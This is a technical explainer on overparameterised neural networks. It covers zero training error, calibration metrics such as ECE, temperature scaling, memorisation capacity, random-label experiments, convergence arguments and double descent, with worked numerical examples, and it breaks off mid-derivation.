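# Interpolation in overparameterised neural networks: zero training error, growing confidence and calibration

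## Confidence, training loss and calibration

A model interpolates its training data when it predicts the given label for every training example, including those whose labels are wrong. Neural networks with enough parameters routinely reach this state. Training can continue to lower the loss afterwards, because the loss depends on the probability the network assigns to each given label, and that probability can keep rising towards one long after the network has stopped making mistakes on the training data. The network still makes mistakes on new data, and it often assigns a probability close to one to those wrong answers.

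Calibration is the agreement between a model's predicted probabilities and the actual rate of correct answers. Forecasters and statisticians worked on it long before anyone applied it to neural networks. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) counts 82 ways of measuring it and traces the surge of recent work to *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017). That paper found that the accurate image classifiers of its day gave much less trustworthy probabilities than the cruder networks of a decade before.

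### One image through a classifier

A common test case is CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, each belonging to one of ten classes such as cats, frogs and trucks. A classifier takes in the colour values of the pixels and outputs ten raw scores, called logits, one per class. Each logit can be any real number.

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose there are only three classes, and that a photograph of a cat produces the logits 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for frog. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

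$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$. The softmax probabilities are 0.844 for cat, 0.114 for dog and 0.042 for frog. The predicted class is the one with the largest probability, cat, and that probability, 0.844, is called the confidence. Adding 5 to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, since they depend only on the differences between logits. Doubling all three logits would keep the prediction as cat but raise the confidence to 0.980.

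The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the largest other logit, in this case 3 − 1 = 2. If the photograph's label had been "dog", the margin would have been −2. The margin is positive when the network's answer is correct and negative when it is wrong.

Cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, averaged over examples. For the cat it is −ln 0.844, or 0.17. With the label "dog" it would have been −ln 0.114, or 2.17, so the loss punishes a confident mistake heavily. Writing the loss of a single example with correct class $y$ in terms of logits is useful for everything later:

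$$\ell = \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{-(z_y - z_j)}\Big)$$

Each term in the sum corresponds to one wrong class and shrinks as the correct class's logit increases relative to the wrong class's. No term reaches zero while the logits are finite.

### Training error and training loss

Researchers divide a dataset before training a network. Guo and colleagues, for instance, split CIFAR-10 into 45,000 images for training, 5,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. The training procedure adjusts the network's parameters using the first group, called the training set. The rest are held-out data. Researchers use the validation images to make choices such as when to stop training, and the test images for the final measurement. Held-out results predict performance on future images only if all the images come from the same source. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and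 Romeijn, 2026) describes this assumption as crucial to the classical theory of learning.

Training error is the share of training examples that the network gets wrong. Training loss is the average cross-entropy over the same examples. It is easy to mix the two up, because early in training they fall together. Take three training images that a two-class network classifies correctly:

| Confidence | Margin | Correct? | Cross-entropy loss |
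|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | yes | 0.511 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | yes | 0.01005 |
| 0.99999 | 11.51 | yes | 0.00001 |

The training error on these three images is exactly zero, but the training loss is 0.174, and the first image accounts for 98% of it. More training can still lower the loss, mostly by raising the confidence on that first image, but it can't lower the error any further. The loss never reaches zero because of the sum in the formula above, so a training log that shows a loss of 0.0000 has rounded it.

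For linear classifiers, whose score is a weighted sum of the inputs, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) state in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that if some set of weights classifies all the training examples correctly, the loss can get arbitrarily close to zero, but no finite weights make it exactly zero. Liu, Cai and Li (2025) note in *Understanding Overparametrization in Survival Models through Interpolation* that a loss that only counts mistakes drops to zero as soon as the model separates the classes, while the logistic loss (cross-entropy for two classes) reaches zero only with unbounded parameters.

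Interpolation is harder to define for softmax classifiers than for models trained on squared error. Belkin (2021), in *Fit without fear*, uses the word for fitting the data exactly, including the noise. A model trained on squared error can do this with finite weights, because it can output the label itself. A softmax network cannot output a probability of exactly one. Liu and colleagues therefore define interpolation by the lowest value the loss can approach, and use a separate term for models that reach that value at finite weights. For classifiers it is simpler to use the training error. A network interpolates when every training margin is positive, which is also how Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, describe the interpolating regime. This includes mislabelled examples, so if a photograph of a cat is labelled "dog", an interpolating network outputs "dog" for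 it.

A network is overparameterised when it has enough adjustable parameters to reach interpolation on a given dataset with a given training procedure. Comparing the number of parameters with the number of examples is only a rough guide, because the same network can fit more examples if it is trained for longer. The definition does not imply that an overparameterised model will predict well or badly on new data. Belkin points out that many interpolating models predict very well, and that interpolation is not necessary for good prediction.

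### Calibration and how to measure it

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy at every level: of 100 predictions made at confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. In symbols, with $\hat{Y}$ the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence,

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

Calibration is a property of a group of predictions. A single prediction at 0.7 is either right or wrong, and neither outcome shows that 0.7 was the correct probability. Calibration also differs from accuracy. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts "cat" with a probability of 0.7 for each of ten pictures, seven of which show cats. The model is perfectly calibrated on those pictures, but it has not learned to distinguish the cats from the rest.

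Since a network rarely gives two images the same confidence, researchers usually sort predictions into bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1.0, and compare each bin's average confidence with its share of correct answers. A reliability diagram plots the results, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, meaning accuracy is lower than confidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. Guo and colleagues warn that the diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap may involve only a few images.

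Expected calibration error, or ECE, puts those counts back in and reduces the diagram to one number. With $n$ predictions in $M$ bins, where $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\, \big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions, 600 at confidence 0.95 and 400 at 0.70. It gets 540 of the first group right, an accuracy of 0.90, and 280 of the second, an accuracy of 0.70. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.05 in the first group and equals it in the second. The expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap weighted by group size, is therefore 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.03, or three percentage points.

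If the model gets 310 of the second group right instead of 280, its accuracy there is 0.775 against a confidence of 0.70, so it is underconfident on that group. The ECE doubles to 0.06, even though average confidence and accuracy over all 1,000 predictions are both 0.85. The formula takes the absolute value of the gap in each bin, so overconfidence in one bin doesn't cancel underconfidence in another.

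ECE can be computed on any labelled dataset, so a calibration figure means little unless the dataset is stated. Training ECE uses the examples from the training set, and test ECE uses held-out ones. *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues, 2022) studies the difference between the two, which can be large. A network that classifies all its training images correctly at confidence 0.999 has a training ECE of 0.001. If its average confidence on held-out images is 0.97 and its accuracy there is 0.80, its test ECE is at least 0.17.

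### What ECE misses

The first weakness of ECE is that it depends on the choice of bins. In the second version of the example above, one wide bin holding all 1,000 predictions would have given an ECE of zero instead of 0.06. Pavlovic gets 0.104 for nine predictions in five bins. With ten bins, the same predictions give 0.176, or 0.236 if a prediction at exactly 0.70 goes into the bin above that edge instead of the one below. Nine predictions are too few for a serious estimate, but the problem remains with realistic numbers. Wide bins hide errors that cancel inside them, while narrow bins hold so few predictions that chance alone produces gaps between confidence and accuracy. For example, a perfectly calibrated model that makes ten predictions at 0.7 gets exactly seven right only about 27% of the time. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) note in *V-ECE* that binned ECE tends to overestimate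 the true error for this reason. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that, without assumptions about the model and the data, no method, binned or not, can reliably estimate a squared version of ECE from a finite sample. Small differences in ECE between two papers therefore mean little unless the papers use the same binning scheme.

ECE also measures calibration only for the top class. Suppose a car's camera system has to choose between "person", "animal" and "nothing there", and gives "nothing there" a probability of 0.70. The remaining 0.30 could fall almost entirely on "animal" or almost entirely on "person". The difference would matter a great deal to a driver, but ECE treats the two outputs as identical. Stricter definitions include class-wise calibration, which checks the probabilities for each class separately, and full multiclass calibration, which requires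 the whole list of probabilities to be jointly calibrated. Top-class calibration remains the most common form, according to Lane, and most published experiments on interpolating networks report it.

### Proper losses

Cross-entropy has a property that makes overconfidence look surprising at first. A loss is proper if, on average, no prediction does better than the true probabilities, and strictly proper if every other prediction does worse. Suppose that 70% of all images that look a certain way really are cats. A model that gives "cat" the probability $q$ has the expected cross-entropy

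$$-0.7 \ln q - 0.3 \ln(1 - q)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $q = 0.7$, where the expected loss is 0.611. The expected loss rises to 0.765 at $q = 0.9$ and 1.389 at $q = 0.99$, because the loss on the rarer non-cats becomes very large. The Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the label, is also strictly proper. The absolute difference between $q$ and the label is not strictly proper, because its average here is $0.7 - 0.4q$, which is smallest at $q = 1$, so minimising it leads to exaggerated confidence.

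So a model that minimised expected cross-entropy over all possible predictors would be calibrated. Real training falls short of that ideal in two ways. First, the training set is only a sample. If each image appears in it once, with one label, the share of "cat" labels for that exact image is either zero or one, and a model minimises training loss by giving the recorded label a probability of one. The true figure of 0.7 can be estimated only from many similar images, and a network flexible enough to treat each image separately can minimise training loss without averaging over them.

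The other concerns the model itself. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, show that the best model in a restricted family can be badly calibrated even with unlimited data. In their example, which has a single input $x$, class 0 is spread evenly from −3 to 1 and class 1 from −1 to 3. The true probability of class 1 is therefore one half between −1 and 1, and 0 or 1 elsewhere. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve, so it gives probabilities well above one half near the right end of the overlap. A constant prediction of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated, but it has a higher loss.

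Błasiok and colleagues also prove that, under a strictly proper loss, a predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment applied to its outputs alone can lower its expected loss. Calibration error can therefore be measured as the loss that the best such adjustment would remove. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, call the remaining loss the refinement error. The 2026 *V-ECE* paper uses the same idea to estimate calibration error without bins. It fits an adjustment on some of the held-out predictions and measures the improvement on the others. On average, this estimate is too low, whereas binned ECE tends to be too high.

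### Temperature scaling

The simplest useful adjustment has one parameter. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a positive number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

With $T = 1$ nothing changes. With $T = 2$, the cat photograph's logits of 3, 1 and 0 become 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence drops from 0.844 to 0.629. As $T$ grows, the class probabilities become nearly equal, and as $T$ approaches zero, the top class's probability approaches 1. Dividing the logits by a positive $T$ doesn't change their order, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same.

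Guo and colleagues freeze the network's parameters and choose $T$ by minimising cross-entropy on the validation set, which takes a fraction of a second. The data must be held out because every margin is positive on the training set of an interpolating network. Lowering $T$ widens all of these margins, so the training loss keeps falling as $T$ goes to zero and no positive $T$ minimises it. Raising $T$ lowers the confidence of every prediction, so temperature scaling cannot repair a model like the one in the second ECE example, which was overconfident in one group and underconfident in the other.

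## Why training error reaches zero

Every training margin can become positive only if some setting of the network's weights classifies all the training examples correctly and training reaches such a setting. A perfect fit may exist that no practical training procedure would find. Whether one exists is a question of counting, while finding it depends on gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest.

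### How many random labels a linear classifier can fit

A linear classifier for two classes predicts a class from the sign of a weighted sum of its $d$ input numbers. Suppose we label $n$ points by tossing a fair coin for each. The labels have nothing to do with the points, so the classifier can only memorise them. In *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities*, Cover (1965) worked out how many labels it can memorise.

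In two dimensions, the classifier is a line through the origin, with one class on each side. As the line turns through a full circle, it crosses each point twice, and each crossing changes the label of one point. The line can therefore produce $2n$ of the $2^n$ possible labellings of $n$ points, or 8 of 16 for four points.

For larger $d$, the count adds one point at a time. Let $C(n,d)$ be the number of labellings of $n$ points that a linear classifier can produce. When a new point arrives, each of these labellings extends to it with at least one label. It extends with both labels only if a separating plane can pass exactly through the new point, since a tiny tilt then puts the point on either side. Forcing the plane through a given point uses up one dimension, so $C(n,d-1)$ labellings have this property, and

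$$C(n+1,d) = C(n,d) + C(n,d-1)$$

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, iterates this to a closed formula. Dividing it by $2^n$ gives the chance that random labels are separable:

$$P(n,d) = \frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}} \sum_{k=0}^{d-1} \binom{n-1}{k}$$

This is also the chance that $n-1$ fair coin flips give at most $d-1$ heads. With $n = 2d$ there are $2d-1$ flips, so exactly one of the two counts, heads or tails, is at most $d-1$. Each is equally likely to be the smaller count, so the chance is exactly one half. The positions of the points do not matter, as long as no $d$ of them are linearly dependent.

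For $d = 100$ the formula gives:

| Points $n$ | Chance that a linear classifier fits random labels |
|---|---|
| 100 | 100% |
| 150 | 99.998% |
| 200 | 50% |
| 250 | 0.07% |

The change gets sharper as $d$ grows. At $n = 1.9d$ the chance is about 77% for $d = 100$, but practically 100% for $d = 10{,}000$. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, concluded that a linear threshold unit has a capacity of two random patterns per adjustable weight. Cover and Efron (1966), in *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*, credit the general geometric theorem behind this result to the 19th-century mathematician Schläfli. If the classifier can also add a constant to the sum, that constant counts as one more weight, and the halfway point moves to $2(d+1)$, as Reed and Marks (1999) explain in *Neural Smithing*.

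A linear classifier on the raw pixels of CIFAR-10 images has 3,072 weights, one for each number in an image. It has even odds of fitting random two-class labels for twice that many images, 6,144, and practically no chance with 50,000. The same rule applies if fixed non-linear functions transform the pixels first, because the classifier is still linear in its weights. With 25,000 such functions, it would have even odds on 50,000 images, provided that every set of 25,000 transformed images is linearly independent. A neural network has more freedom to fit the labels because training also adjusts the functions.

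### Networks that can fit any labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, proved that a small two-layer network can fit any labels at all on $n$ distinct points, with certainty. The network uses rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for a negative input and the input itself for a positive one:

$$c(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j \max(a \cdot x - b_j,\ 0)$$

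The vector $a$ holds $d$ weights, and $b$ and $w$ hold $n$ each, so the network has $2n + d$ parameters. The proof starts with an $a$ that sends the points to different positions $x_1 < x_2 < \dots < x_n$ on a line. It then places the thresholds between them, so that $b_1 < x_1 < b_2 < x_2 < \dots < b_n < x_n$. The first point activates only the first unit, the second point only the first two, and the $n$th point all of them. The output weights $w$ can then be set in order, each one correcting the output on one more point without changing the outputs on earlier points.

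Suppose three points land at 1, 2 and 3, with thresholds at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 and labels +1, −1 and +1. The first point gives $0.5\,w_1 = 1$, so $w_1 = 2$. The second gives $1.5 \times 2 + 0.5\,w_2 = -1$, so $w_2 = -8$. The third gives $2.5 \times 2 - 1.5 \times 8 + 0.5\,w_3 = 1$, so $w_3 = 16$. The function zigzags through the three labels, and its weights grow in magnitude with each point.

For 50,000 colour images of 28 by 28 pixels, $2n + d$ is 102,352 weights. Image classifiers of that time had a million or more.

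Memorisation capacity is the number of examples that a network of a given size can fit, whatever their labels. Later constructions have greatly reduced the size needed to fit $n$ examples. *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers* (Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie, 2018) showed that a three-layer network needs only on the order of $\sqrt{n}$ hidden units for most datasets, although it still has about $n$ weights between its two hidden layers. *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) reduced the total number of weights to about $\sqrt{n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, when the input dimension is fixed and no two points are too close together.

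A network with far fewer weights than training examples can fit them all by storing the dataset in the digits of its weights. In *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, Yang and Yang (2026) describe a network that first maps each input to a single number, then looks up two long integers that hold the positions and labels of a block of examples. It reads out the digits layer by layer until it finds the matching entry. Fitting 50,000 random two-class labels means storing 50,000 bits. With $\sqrt{50{,}000} \approx 224$ weights, each would have to carry about 224 bits, but the standard format for network weights has 32. Nobody expects ordinary training to find such a solution, so we can learn little about real networks from this result.

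There is also little theory for the architectures people use on images. *Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Nets* (2026) cites only one earlier result on convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. It also reports that the network size needed to fit a particular dataset can depend on how its classes are arranged in space instead of on the number of examples. Real photographs are probably much easier to fit than the worst case.

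### Training on random labels

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether ordinary training finds a perfect fit. They replaced the label of each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with a random one and trained standard networks with the same settings they had used for the real labels. The networks were small versions of Inception and AlexNet, which are convolutional, and multilayer perceptrons, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. The results below are the percentages of images classified correctly, all from training without weight decay, cropping or other explicit regularisation.

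| Network | Weights | Training, true labels | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Perceptron, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

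Networks trained on random labels do no better on test data than guessing among ten classes, but surprisingly, they still fit the training data. Fitting random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting real ones, with no change to the learning rate. Networks also fitted images made of pure noise, and began to fit these sooner than photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise images lie further apart than photographs of the same kind of object, which would make them easier to tell apart.

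On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, the larger Inception V3 network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels without tuning for the task, so it did not quite interpolate. The perceptron with one hidden layer also fell short, getting about 330 of the 50,000 images wrong despite having nearly twelve times $2n + d$ weights. The theorem does not directly cover that perceptron, because its construction needs a hidden unit for every example and the perceptron had 512. But the perceptron's result does show that having far more than $2n + d$ weights does not guarantee that training will reach zero error.

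These experiments show that networks do not need to find rules in the images to reach zero training error. They do find such rules in real images, or they would not get 85% on the test set.

Other models have this flexibility too. Zhang and colleagues exactly fitted MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by solving a system of linear equations with one unknown per training image. This took under three minutes and gave a test error of 1.2%. Wilson (2025) points out in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that a Gaussian process, an older statistical method, reproduces the results of the CIFAR-10 experiment with partly random labels, including the perfect fit.

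### Why gradient descent finds the fit

The loss of a neural network is not a simple bowl, so gradient descent could in principle get stuck somewhere with many examples still wrong. The best-developed explanation of why it usually doesn't get stuck starts from the square loss. Let the labels be +1 and −1, let $f(w; x_i)$ be the network's output on example $i$ with weights $w$, and let $r$ be the list of errors $r_i = f(w; x_i) - y_i$. The loss is

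$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i r_i^2$$

Let $J$ be the table with one row per training example that records how that example's output responds to a change in each weight. The gradient of the loss is $J^\top r$, and its squared length is $r^\top K r$, where $K = JJ^\top$ is an $n \times n$ matrix known as the tangent kernel. If the smallest eigenvalue of $K$ is $\lambda$, then $r^\top K r \geq \lambda \sum_i r_i^2 = 2\lambda L$. With $\mu = 2\lambda$ this reads

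$$\|\nabla L(w)\|^2 \geq \mu\, L(w)$$

This is a form of the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, so the slope can be zero only where the loss is zero. In *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020) made this condition the basis of a general account of how large networks train.

Exponential decay follows in two lines. If the weights move continuously downhill, the loss changes at the rate $dL/dt = -\|\nabla L\|^2$, which is at most $-\mu L$. Hence

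$$L(t) \leq L(0)\, e^{-\mu t}$$

Actual training takes steps of some size $\eta$. If $\eta \leq 1/\beta$, where $\beta$ bounds how fast the gradient changes, each step reduces the loss by at least $\tfrac{\eta}{2}\|\nabla L\|^2$ and so multiplies it by at most $1 - \eta\mu/2$. With $\eta\mu/2 = 0.01$, 1,000 steps reduce the loss by a factor of at least 23,000.

The bound on the loss also bounds training error. A misclassified example has an output of the wrong sign, so its output differs from its label by at least 1 and it contributes at least ½ to the loss. Once the total loss falls below ½, no example can be misclassified, so training error is zero. A network that starts with outputs near zero on 50,000 examples has a loss of about 25,000. If the loss falls by 1% per step, it drops below ½ after 1,077 steps.

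The loss does not have to be convex. For example, a "network" that multiplies two weights, $f = uv$, and has to output 1 has the loss $L = \tfrac{1}{2}(uv - 1)^2$. Its squared gradient norm is $2(u^2 + v^2)L$, so the inequality holds everywhere except near $u = v = 0$, where the gradient vanishes although the loss is ½. The solutions form the curve $uv = 1$. Liu, Zhu and Belkin argue that this is typical of models with more weights than examples, which have curved surfaces of solutions and violate the inequality only on a small part of the weight space. With fewer weights than examples, $K$ always has a zero eigenvalue, so the argument does not apply.

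In a sufficiently wide network with random initial weights, $\lambda$ is generally positive at the start of training, as long as the data are not degenerate (for instance, no two inputs should be multiples of each other). It stays positive because the curvature of the outputs shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$ as the width $m$ grows. Within a fixed distance of the initial weights, the outputs of a wide network are therefore almost linear in the weights, and $K$ hardly changes.

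The same inequality limits the total length of the weights' downhill path to $2\sqrt{L(0)/\mu}$, so a wide enough network reaches zero loss before its weights leave the region where the inequality holds. Liu, Zhu and Belkin prove this for convolutional and residual networks too, but only with smooth activation functions. They expect the same result for ReLUs, which aren't smooth.

In practice, training uses stochastic gradient descent, which computes each gradient from a small random batch of examples. Because the batches are random, the step size normally has to shrink over time for training to converge. Bassily, Belkin and Ma (2018) showed in *On exponential convergence of SGD in non-convex over-parametrized learning* that if a model can interpolate, a constant step size gives exponential convergence under the same inequality. At a perfect fit every example's gradient is zero, so every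 batch's gradient is zero too, and the weights stop changing.

This probably explains only some of real training. *A Local Polyak-Lojasiewicz and Descent Lemma of Gradient Descent* (2025) notes that most proofs of fast convergence assume infinitely small steps, infinite width, special initial weights or the square loss. Networks in the nearly linear regime also learn features less well and predict less accurately than ordinary ones.

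Some small networks fit their data even though the argument does not apply to them. Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026), in *Flat oceans*, trained a network with about 67,000 weights on 60,000 MNIST digits, each with ten target outputs, and reached a mean squared error below 0.0001. With 600,000 targets and only 67,000 weights, the tangent kernel must have many zero eigenvalues, so the network could not have fitted every possible set of targets. It could fit the MNIST targets because they have enough structure.

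### What changes with cross-entropy

No fixed $\mu$ makes the inequality above hold for cross-entropy. With two classes, if the network assigns probability $p$ to the correct label, the loss on that example is $-\ln p$ and its slope with respect to the margin has size $1 - p$.

| Probability of the correct label | Loss | Squared slope | Squared slope divided by loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
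| 0.99 | 0.01005 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 0.99999 | 0.00001 | 0.0000000001 | 0.00001 |

The ratio in the last column approaches zero as the example becomes well fitted. The squared slope is then roughly the square of the loss, so the loss no longer shrinks exponentially but in proportion to $1/t$. Each further tenfold reduction in the loss takes about ten times as long as the one before.

Training error still reaches zero in finite time. Let $L$ be the loss summed over all examples, and suppose again that the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel stays at or above $\lambda$. While any training example is misclassified, its $1 - p$ is at least ½, so the squared gradient is at least $\lambda/4$ and the loss falls at a rate of at least $\lambda/4$. Since the loss cannot go below zero, the last mistake must disappear within a time of $4L(0)/\lambda$. Unlike the square loss, whose gradient is zero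 at a perfect fit, cross-entropy always has a nonzero gradient, and the weights keep growing.

### The interpolation threshold

The interpolation threshold is the point at which a training procedure begins to reach zero training error. For a given dataset, it is the size of the smallest network that reaches zero error, and for a given network, it is the size of the largest dataset that the network can be trained to fit. In linear regression with noisy targets, the threshold lies where the number of weights equals the number of examples. For a linear classifier with coin-flip labels, by Cover's count, it lies where the number of weights is half the number of examples. If a plane separates the two classes, the classifier can fit any number of examples.

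Label noise therefore moves the threshold a long way, and so does the length of training. Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, gave wrong labels to a random 30% of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained perceptrons for up to a million epochs, an epoch being one pass through the training set. Their largest network had six hidden layers and about 14 million weights, nearly 300 per image. It learned only the correctly labelled images in the first 100 epochs, then fitted the wrong labels between about epochs 100 and 7,000. Longer training thus took the network across the threshold with no change in its number of weights. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that networks took longer to fit CIFAR-10 as the share of random labels rose, but fitted it perfectly at every level.

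The optimiser also matters, because in the continuous picture the decay of the loss depends on the sum of all the step sizes. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the learning rate by 0.95 after every epoch, so their training could never add up to more than 20 epochs at the initial rate. A network that needs more than that to fit its last few examples will probably never fit them. Kubo and colleagues used a different optimiser, Adam, with a fixed and very small learning rate of 0.00001, which is partly why their networks needed thousands of epochs.

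### Double descent of test error

Textbooks used to draw test error as a U-shaped curve, because a growing model first captures more of the real pattern and then starts to fit noise. In double descent, test error peaks near the interpolation threshold and can fall again as the model grows beyond it.

A small regression problem shows where the peak comes from. Suppose two examples have features (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), and noise makes their targets 1 and 1.5. With two weights, there is exactly one perfect fit. The second weight has to turn a difference of 0.1 in the feature into 0.5 in the target, so it must be 5, and any new example with a large second feature will get an extreme prediction. If the model also has a third feature, which is 0 for the first example and 1 for the second, there are infinitely many perfect fits. Gradient descent starting from zero finds the one with the smallest weights,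 which are 1, 0.05 and 0.495. The model still fits the noise, but the effect is spread over more weights and distorts predictions less.

Kubo and colleagues summarise theoretical work in which the test error of unregularised linear regression grows without limit at the threshold. The effect gets stronger with more label noise. It can also appear during training, with test loss rising while the network fits the wrong labels and falling again afterwards. In their own experiment, the test loss began its second fall after about 7,000 epochs, but only in the largest of the three networks. The two smaller networks fitted the wrong labels just as well by the end but showed no second descent, so fitting noise perfectly is evidently not enough to produce one.

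Two papers from 2025 argue, for different reasons, that double descent has received too much attention. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, count it among the edge cases that rarely matter in applications. The curve depends on measuring complexity by the number of weights, which may be a poor measure for non-linear models. Suitable regularisation, including early stopping, is expected to remove the peak, which also generally does not appear in the large studies of how language and vision models improve with size. Jeffares and van der Schaar grant that research on double descent has improved the general understanding of memorisation and overfitting.

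Wilson argues that the effect was never a mystery. It appears in linear models and random forests, and papers had described it by 1989 at the latest. In his explanation, which resembles the small example above, adding weights beyond the threshold leaves more directions that the data do not determine, and training finds simpler fits.

Both criticisms seem fair, but neither contradicts the finding that large networks can fit all their training data, noise included, and still predict well. The practical lesson, narrower than the excitement suggested, is that an unregularised model that can only just fit noisy data is often the worst one to use.

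### When networks do not interpolate

Many networks never reach zero training error, sometimes because no exact fit exists. If two identical images have different labels, no network can fit both, because it must give them the same output. A dataset can also be too large for the network to fit. Liu, Zhu and Belkin note that models with billions of weights often train on comparably large datasets. They suggest that such models behave as if they were overparameterised for most of training, even though no exact fit exists. Wilson says that large language models are in many cases not overparameterised at all.

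Data augmentation makes the training set harder to fit by showing the network altered copies of each image. A random 28-by-28 crop from a 32-by-32 image has 25 positions, so CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images become 1.25 million distinct inputs. Zhang and colleagues' small Inception network still reached 100% training accuracy with these crops. On ImageNet, augmentation alone lowered Inception V3's training accuracy from 99.53% to 92.33% and raised its test accuracy from 59.80% to 72.95%.

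Weight decay adds a penalty of $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\|w\|^2$ to the loss. With all weights at zero, a ten-class network typically gives every class a probability of 0.1 and has an average loss of ln 10, or 2.30. The minimum penalised loss can't be higher than that, so the squared weights at that minimum sum to at most $4.61/\alpha$. If fitting the last few examples requires larger weights, the network at that minimum misclassifies them. The weight decay needed to prevent a perfect fit varies a lot between networks. With weight decay on, AlexNet failed to converge on random CIFAR-10 labels, whereas Inception and the perceptrons still fitted them perfectly. On ImageNet with random labels, weight decay cut Inception V3's training accuracy from 95.20% to 87.81%.

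Training error can also stay above zero because training ends before the network has fitted all the data. Belkin observes that practitioners typically stop before the optimiser has fully converged, and the label-noise experiment shows how much a network may have left unfitted at that stage. In the extreme case, which much language-model pre-training comes close to, training makes a single pass over the data. Each example then contributes to only one small update, so the network has little opportunity to memorise it.

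## How confidence grows after every training example is fitted

A network that has reached zero training error can keep lowering its loss by enlarging its logits. Multiplying every logit by a number $s > 1$, which is equivalent to using a temperature of $1/s$, widens every positive margin. This lowers the loss on every training example without changing any prediction.

Take again three correctly classified training images with confidences of 0.6, 0.99 and 0.99999:

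| All logits multiplied by | Confidence on the first image | Average loss | Training error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.174 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.692 | 0.123 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.884 | 0.041 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.983 | 0.006 | 0 |

A single misclassified training example would limit this growth in confidence. Suppose a two-class model gets 99 of 100 training examples right, with a margin of 2 on each of them and −2 on the one it gets wrong. Scaling up the logits by a factor $s$ moves the loss on the 99 examples towards zero, but the loss on the mistake grows without limit. The total loss is smallest at $s = 2.3$, where the model's confidence is 0.99, the same as its accuracy. Once the model fits the last example too, no finite $s$ minimises the loss.

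Almost every classifier ends in a linear layer, and multiplying that layer's weights by $s$ multiplies the logits by $s$. An interpolating network can therefore always lower its training loss by scaling up these weights, whatever its other layers compute, unless something outside the loss, such as weight decay or rounding errors, prevents it.

### A single training example

Gradient descent reaches larger logits gradually. The rate is easiest to see in a linear two-class model trained on one example. Let $x$ be the input, $y = \pm 1$ the label, $w$ the weights and $m = y\, w \cdot x$ the margin. The loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-m})$, and its slope with respect to $m$ is $-1/(1 + e^m)$, the negative of the probability the model gives to the wrong class.

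Under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small, the weights change at the rate $y\,x/(1 + e^m)$. The margin then obeys

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = \frac{c}{1 + e^m}$$

where $c$ is the squared length of $x$. Multiplying both sides by $1 + e^m$ and integrating from a margin of zero gives

$$m + e^m = ct + 1$$

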